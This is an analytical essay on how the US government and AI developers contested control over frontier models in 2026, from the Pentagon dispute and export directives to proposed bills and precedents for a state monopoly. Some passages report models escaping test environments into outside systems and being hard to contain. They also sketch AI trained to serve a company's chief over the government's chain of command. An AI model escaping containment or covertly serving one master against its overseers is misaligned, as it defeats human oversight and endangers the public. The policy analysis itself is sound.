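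Whether a model is good enough to carry out autonomous attacks is mainly a question for testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before they approve it, and Anthropic knows a good deal about how its models fail. A contract could have ruled out autonomous attacks until a model made fewer than an agreed number of errors in agreed trials. The exclusion would then have looked less like a moral veto, and the Pentagon would have had a way to end it. A commander might still reasonably accept a less reliable weapon if jammed communications made human control impossible and the alternative was defeat.

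This approach would not work for surveillance, because a more reliable model makes mass surveillance easier. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about what a government should be able to do to its citizens, so better test results would not address it.

Claude's unpredictability also supported both sides' arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. But unpredictability is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, and the models that replaced Claude are unpredictable too.

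Before signing a contract, either the developer or the military can refuse the deal. Once the model is running on military computers, the military has most of the practical control, whatever the contract says. The developer still has power because only it can train the next version, and AI is improving so fast that an old model soon becomes a serious handicap. A customer that is content with an old model, however, can ignore the developer for a long time.

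### What dependence did to the Pentagon's demands

The dispute supports the premise that states do not let private companies decide how to use capabilities that are very important to national security. Hegseth already ran the Pentagon when it awarded Anthropic a contract with both exclusions in July 2025, but within months his department wanted them removed. A change of president therefore can't explain this reversal, though it does explain why the government dropped its reporting rules for AI developers that year.

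Growing dependence is a more likely explanation. In March 2026 Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. A restriction matters more once a system is in daily wartime use, because it could then affect a battle rather than inconvenience a few analysts on a trial project. Ideology probably played a part too. In his January memo, Hegseth put the new contract rule under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

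The Pentagon relied on its power as a customer. It asked Anthropic for a contract term, threatened the company and then excluded it. It did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act or try to take ownership. Its spending gave it only modest leverage, since the agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Hegseth's ban on contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic, which feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures.

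Anthropic still did not give in, so the Pentagon failed to gain authority over how Claude was used and turned to models from suppliers with fewer objections. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

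Dependence can therefore lead a government to diversify instead of taking more control. A customer with several good suppliers can do without any one of them, and in 2026 the leading developers were close enough in capability for a government to switch between them. If one company pulled far ahead, the government would have to accept the company's limits on use, go without the best model or compel the company to cooperate. It would be much more tempted to use compulsion than it was in 2026.

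But a developer with a unique model also has more bargaining power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports in the court record indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos around that time. The designation under the 2018 law was already in force. Some officials seem to have wanted the model enough to work with a company that their colleagues called a threat.

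### A quarrel with one company

The dispute may have less to do with AI than with the Trump administration's dislike of Anthropic. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The California court found no discussion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The administration also imposed the export licences that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June.

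The D.C. Circuit majority set out a timeline of the dispute, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company refused the contract term.

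The treatment of other developers doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said that users of Maven, the military's AI targeting and intelligence system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that its rivals never raised the same concerns. If that is true, Anthropic was the only company to refuse, and nobody knows what would have happened to a developer that refused but was on better terms with the president.

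OpenAI's terms may be a better comparison. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. If he was right, the Pentagon was at least consistent, but if the layer meaningfully restricts military use, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it punished Anthropic for wanting.

The demand for "all lawful uses" was probably not aimed at Anthropic in particular, because the January memo applied to every AI supplier. The penalty is harder to explain as general policy. A customer that can't agree on terms normally ends the contract and buys elsewhere, but the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out. It also tried to cut Anthropic off from non-military business. Another administration might well have made the same demand and then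 ended the contract without penalizing the company.

Even if the quarrel was personal, it may affect other AI companies. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain the business Anthropic was losing.

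## Who decides whether a model is released

Authority over how a model is used matters only once a customer has the model. Before that, someone has to decide whether to release it outside the developer. In early 2026 American companies made those decisions themselves, and by the summer the federal government was making some of them.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations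 that maintain critical software. They could then repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

No law required this. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous has already accepted the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes a little too far, because a company can accept that release decisions need care without accepting that the state should make them. But Anthropic was choosing which banks and software makers would get protection first, and a government could reasonably ask why a private company should make that choice.

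Within a month, White House officials objected to Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). They cited security, and reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without slowing the government's own use of the model. The second concern is more that of a customer than of a regulator. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

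About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The new total of about 200 was well above the number officials had opposed, and neither side explained what had changed. Anthropic seems to have waited for the officials even though they had not invoked any legal power to stop it.

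The restriction could only delay wider access to models of this class. Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, and it was already investigating a report that members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

On the same day as the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, the NSA's director uses the agency's secret benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. This is close to what Anthropic had done with Mythos, except that the government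 helps choose the partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not from the public release. Anthropic gave its first partners a model in April and released a public model of the same class about two months later, in June. On that timetable, officials who used the full 30 days would see a model about three months before the public did.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens or at AI research might never qualify.

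Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to the one section, and the order's closing provisions leave agencies with whatever powers other laws give them. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including classified tests and a review period that the government manages. With these in place, a later president could make the scheme compulsory without having to create much else.

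### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to vetted partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person could use either version, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported.

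Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive left Americans free to use both models but took effect immediately. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so answering any request might have been an offence, and it shut both models down worldwide. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

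The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In his account, officials considered the weakness serious, asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

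Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reported that several weaker public models, including some from other companies, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little risk, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead.

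Officials could defend a short pause. One gap in a model's safeguards may be the first sign of a larger one, and eighteen days without a product do less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. But requiring a licence for foreigners' access was a strange way to get that pause. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto could not. Commerce seems to have used export law because that law let it act immediately.

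### Whether a reply from a chatbot is an export

The legal basis was weak in several places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation might justify keeping Fable 5 from Russian intelligence officers, but it is hard to see how it covers Canadian civilians.

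A more basic problem is that it is unclear what Anthropic has exported, since someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never receives the weights or the code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

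The department's best answer is probably that a rival can use the replies for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the compiled version, slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules don't treat showing the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but it gets weaker if distillation turns out to be much easier than reconstructing code. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers distil its models.

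Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the authority was at least plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. The model's weights fit the law better, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might be the people needed to fix the problem.

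Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted it a week later, which removed Legion's main grievance. The doubts about the law therefore did little to restrain officials. A company facing criminal penalties can't keep a model running while it waits for a judge, and if the government settles within three weeks, there may never be a ruling.

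### How the restriction ended

Lutnick relaxed the rule in a second letter on 26 June. The letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first because the government knew who would be using it.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports both the request and the end of Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. It could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its best models in one evening.

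The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Under Lutnick's terms, reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found. Anthropic itself listed further commitments for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It promised officials early access to each model and its safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests more often.

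Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any system of approvals. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5.

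The government never published its reasons. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House first, and said the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what the department thought was wrong with the old ones.

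Officials also did not explain which military-intelligence use they feared, or why they restricted only Anthropic if other models could do the same things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes the suspicion that the administration was targeting the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The request to OpenAI, made before its launch, counts somewhat against this suspicion because it shows that the worry about powerful models extended to a developer on better terms with the White House. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and received it after its launch.

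Kessler also told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, and that no such review was required. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) had asked how voluntary the June scheme really was, and Kessler's reply answered that fairly directly.

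### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The administration settled the details of the voluntary scheme in early August at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did not publish the result and that smaller developers were unhappy. They had reason to be, since a company that wasn't at the meeting could fail to meet expectations it had never seen.

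The next agreement was public. On 29 September, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes the developer of Grok. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems get fixed.

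The two-page accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord gives no official a veto over a release. The company hires and pays the auditor, who reports any serious fault to the company's board.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies set deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". The deadline for internal teams and auditors is the end of the year, and the one for technical controls is in January. Stan adds that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. But the dates make a failure easy to see, and the companies have known since June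 that the same administration can act without much notice.

### What Congress and Amodei propose

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for binding rules by 4 December, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

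Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less in advance about what might get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is the licensing that Trump's order disclaimed. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the rate METR currently estimates, it would be about thirty times as long by then.

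Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one. But the wait and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

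| Measure | Who decides | Stage | Binding? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer, on whether to take part; the NSA's director, on which models count | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No; in force | No penalty under the order, but Commerce has threatened to use other powers |
| June export directive | The Commerce Secretary | After release, in this case | Yes; lifted on 30 June | Criminal and civil penalties |
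| White House Accord | The company's staff and board, with an auditor it hires | Training and deployment | No; first deadline 31 December | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Once officials judge a model dangerous | If enacted, though without binding safety standards | The government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Before release | If enacted | No approval, so no lawful release |
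| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in Commerce, with evaluators inside companies | Development as well as release | If enacted; still a discussion draft | The government could block the model; developers would be liable for its unintended actions against third parties |
| Amodei's plan | The government, using outside tests | Training, and before a much stronger model helps build the next | If enacted; an outline for legislation | The government could block the training |

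### Models that nobody releases

A rule that takes effect at release does not apply to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. This gap was fairly theoretical until 24 November, when Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

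Under a pure release rule, that last option would count as a success. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from an earlier example, has a model that would fail the government's test but doubles the pace of Halden's research. The regulator refuses to approve the model, so Halden uses it to develop the next one instead. A year later, Halden has made two years' progress. Officials believe they stopped a dangerous model, but they know less about what Halden has than they did before. Halden can't keep everything to itself for long, because its chips are expensive and it loses the revenue from a release. But it could cover its costs by selling a weaker model that the stronger one helped build.

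Keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it harmless, as Anthropic told Axios. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems without authorization, Mascellino notes, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. An unreleased model's weights can also be stolen. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how developers run and contain their models.

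Most of what the government did in 2026 leaves this gap open. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from a planned release to partners, so the period has no start date if a developer plans no such release. Export law applies inside a company only to its foreign staff. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but their American colleagues could have kept using them, and an AI agent working on the company's code has no nationality. The accord does cover training, but only as a promise.

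The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan come closest to closing the gap, because both would put evaluators where the models are. Amodei's waiting period targets the use that matters most for an intelligence explosion. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by roughly half to three-quarters in 60 to 90 days, so a developer that waited alone would give up a real advantage and could hardly keep to the wait. This is a good reason to require it by law.

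Such a law would be harder to write than a release rule. A release happens publicly on a particular day, but internal use starts gradually, as engineers try out half-trained versions of a model. Officials would have to choose the point at which the law applies, perhaps the first time the model works on the company's own research. They would also have to know when a model reached that point, and as of December 2026 no federal law required developers to tell them.

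### Rising control, made up as it went along

Federal control over releases rose during 2026. In early April, Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos. By July, Anthropic had promised officials early access to its most important models, OpenAI had cleared a list of customers with them, and the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects to see advanced models early, even though the order makes this voluntary.

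The government also improvised its control. The June order followed Mythos, the export directive followed one company's report about another, and the accord followed a summer of break-ins by models under test. Officials used a power designed for shipments abroad because they had none designed for controlling model releases, and Congress passed no law giving them one. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the secrecy of the August framework, and the same criticism applies to the reasons for the June letter.

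Improvised control can still be strong. A developer can appeal against a licensing decision but not easily against a private request, and nobody outside may know that officials made one. Such control is less durable than licensing, because a new president could stop asking or a court could rule that remote access is not an export. The events of June look like a small version of the ratchet, since the directive lasted 18 days and Anthropic's commitments to the government outlasted it. Those commitments are still only promises, and a developer deciding whether to keep similar ones has one case to learn from. If Sacks's account is right, officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and it lost both models because it refused.

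## The argument that states will seek a monopoly

Federal officials spent much of 2026 arguing with companies about who could use their models, but they left the models in the companies' hands. Some people expect states to claim exclusive possession of superintelligence as it gets closer. They reason that whoever holds a superintelligence could rival or overpower a state, and that states do not tolerate such power in private hands. They also argue that lesser controls, such as licences and inspections, would fail because spies can steal weights and a company can stop cooperating.

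This is a much bolder forecast than a general tightening of control, because a monopoly requires a ban on everyone else.

The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises. A state that could not tolerate a private superintelligence might forbid everyone, including itself, to build one. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme anyway. A government that expected a rival to cheat in the same way would have a strong reason to build a superintelligence itself, so the argument is more convincing when states distrust each other.

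### How a company could threaten a state

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes two ways the leading AI company could come to threaten a government. Both begin with an intelligence explosion that puts one company far ahead of the others.

In the first case, the government becomes dependent on the company. Software developers already need AI to find and fix the flaws that other people's AI can find. Cotra expects auditors, police forces and armies to need AI for similar reasons. If one company's system were far better than any other, nothing else could check it, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could train the system to follow its chief executive instead of the government's chain of command, which would in effect fill the government with double agents.

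In the second scenario, the company keeps its best system to itself and sells nothing. It uses the system as an enormous superintelligent workforce and develops weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra calls this plausible, depending on how fast AI improves.

The first route is more worrying for a government because it could happen through ordinary purchases, without a secret weapons programme. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude was a mild version of this, and it ended within months only because competitors had models that were nearly as good.

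### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra's analysis depends on the difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and both improve at the same rate. Halden's capability advantage is 2 raised to the number of doublings in three months. At METR's current estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. If capability doubled every two weeks, there would be six and a half doublings in three months, and the advantage would be 2^6.5, or about 90.

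If the competitor's model had a time horizon of 27 hours, Halden's would have one of about 48 hours in the first case and about 2,400 hours in the second, which is more than a year of full-time work.

On the day Halden's research speeds up, Halden is still only 1.8 times ahead. Its lead grows to a factor of 90 by the time the competitor reaches the same point three months later. Officials watching closely would have those three months to act. The calculation also assumes that Halden has enough chips to keep up the pace and that nobody steals its weights.

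A 90-fold advantage in task length gives Halden better plans and designs, but not yet the soldiers, missiles or factories it would need for military power. To fight a state, Halden would have to obtain materials, test its weapons and build them in large numbers. A government could notice much of that and cut the power to Halden's data centres. Even a long lead in weapons may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin.

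Cyberattacks are different because they need no factories. A model good enough at hacking could shut down power grids or banks within days. So the first premise is easier to believe as a claim about harm than as a claim about conquest. The argument may need only the claim about harm, since no American government would let a company keep a nuclear bomb, even though one bomb would not let the company overpower the United States.

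### The atomic monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for the second premise, that states do not tolerate such power in private hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, regardless of who had produced it. After sixty days, nobody could possess or transfer any without the Commission's permission. Only the Commission could own a plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Even buying or selling uranium ore generally required a licence.

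Congress controlled knowledge just as tightly. "Restricted data" meant all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided the data was safe to publish. A private scientist's discovery could therefore be secret from the moment it was made. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and required inventors to report new inventions of this kind to the Commission.

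The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised fair compensation to private owners, but there were few to compensate because the government had built the industry during the war. According to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983), the Commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947 and kept the Army's practice of hiring private corporations to run them. Business therefore had a large role even under exclusive state possession.

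The full monopoly lasted eight years. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced a token amount of electricity in December 1951, and companies became interested in nuclear power. Time's *The Atom* reported that the Commission itself would ask Congress to let companies buy, lease or borrow fissionable material and build their own reactors. By 1954, Buck writes, the country had enough uranium for its military needs. Congress let companies own reactors that year, but not the fuel.

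On 26 August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law ending the requirement that the government own nuclear fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the control it needed. Under a clause reprinted by CustomsMobile, the law does not diminish the government's existing authority.

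The nuclear precedent therefore supports the premise in the case of weapons, which remain a state monopoly in the United States. But the state gave up ownership of material with both military and civilian uses once a civilian industry wanted it, and relied on licences instead. The monopoly also applied only at home, and did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949.

### The failure to contain cryptography

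Strong cryptography is the best precedent against the premise. Intelligence agencies care about it a great deal because it can stop them from reading what they intercept. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics discovered the idea independently and published it in 1976, and after that no government could have a monopoly on it.

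The US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by treating it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. For much of the 1990s, the encryption they could easily sell abroad typically used 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in about eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held part of a key that would let police listen in with legal authority. The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption without giving police access.

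By then strong encryption was already available for free. Phil Zimmermann had released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, so people in other countries could scan it and rebuild the program. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions.

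Officials were losing the fight over encryption because anyone could copy the software, foreign companies could write their own, and banks and online shops needed encryption that worked, not because they had stopped caring about intelligence gathering. This was not a full test of a state's determination, since Congress did not ban strong encryption inside the United States. A defender of the premise can also reply that encryption hides messages but can't destroy anything. That is a good reply, but it narrows the premise to the claim that states refuse to tolerate private power to destroy on a large scale, since they can learn to live with private power that only makes their work harder.

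### Which precedent AI resembles

| Feature | Fissionable material, 1946 | Strong cryptography, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enrichment plants and reactors | None; an ordinary computer is enough | Huge data centres for training; far fewer chips to run one copy |
| Copying | Impossible; each bomb needs its own material | Almost free | Almost free for weights, but each running copy needs chips |
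| Who had it first | The government | Intelligence agencies, then academics independently | Private companies |
| Civilian demand | Very little yet | Growing fast with the web | Very large |
| What a private holder could do | Destroy a city | Keep secrets from spies and police | Serious cyberattacks; the rest is disputed |

A state could enforce a ban on privately training frontier models, which is more like enriching uranium, by watching data centres and the supply of chips. Possessing a finished model is more like possessing encryption software, and a ban on it would be very hard to enforce once the weights had spread. A monopoly on superintelligence would therefore have to begin before anyone published or stole the first such system. Even then, it would weaken if better methods made training much cheaper.

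A monopoly would also be harder to impose on AI than it was on atomic energy. Congress nationalized almost nothing in 1946, because the government already owned the plants. To create a comparable monopoly today, it would have to take over or close some of the country's most valuable businesses. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office in June 2026, values half the stock of the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion. At that valuation, buying all of it would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. Banning only the companies' stronger models would cost much less, though the companies might still sue.

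However, a state might hold on to a superintelligence for longer than it held on to reactor fuel, because peaceful and military uses would probably be harder to separate. The Atomic Energy Commission could separate them by giving hospitals and universities fissionable material in amounts too small for a bomb. A superintelligence that could design a new medicine could probably design a new pathogen as well, and nobody can hand out a harmless fraction of its weights. A state could let people use the system through a filtered service, as developers do now, but whoever held the weights would have all of its abilities.

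### Theft and sabotage

The third premise, that lesser controls will fail, rests largely on evidence of poor security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including staff of the leading developers, former special forces soldiers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States.

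A former OpenAI researcher described two serious flaws in the company's security. One could give a user access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. According to the researcher, the company left both unfixed for months. Other researchers said that some individual ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

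Sabotage would be even cheaper. Former special forces soldiers inspected a large data centre and described an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and put a $2 billion site out of action. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

Theft and sabotage make each other worse. If an attacker destroys the best-defended data centre, the developer must either stop work or move to a weaker site, where the weights are easier to steal. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, sabotage the original project and let Chinese companies finish the work. A private company can improve its own security, but it can't lawfully attack a foreign intelligence service. Harris and Harris think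 no superintelligence project would be secure without such attacks, so the state would have to be involved.

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted. The evidence also dates from April 2025, and the developers have had time to improve since then. The general picture is still believable. RAND's security levels, which Belfield applied to the industry in 2024, supported the same conclusion, and Harris and Harris also cite the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

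Poor security is a reason for the state to help guard the weights, but state ownership would not be enough to protect them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret military programme with guards, censors and fenced-off towns. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed the plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, which used it for its first bomb.

### Companies that stop cooperating

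A company could also defeat lesser controls by turning against the government. It could hide what its models can do, refuse to supply them in a crisis or train them to serve its managers. Concealment may already happen in a mild form. Dozens of people in government and at the companies complained to Harris and Harris that some developers used their policy teams to filter what officials heard and did not let the researchers who knew most talk to officials.

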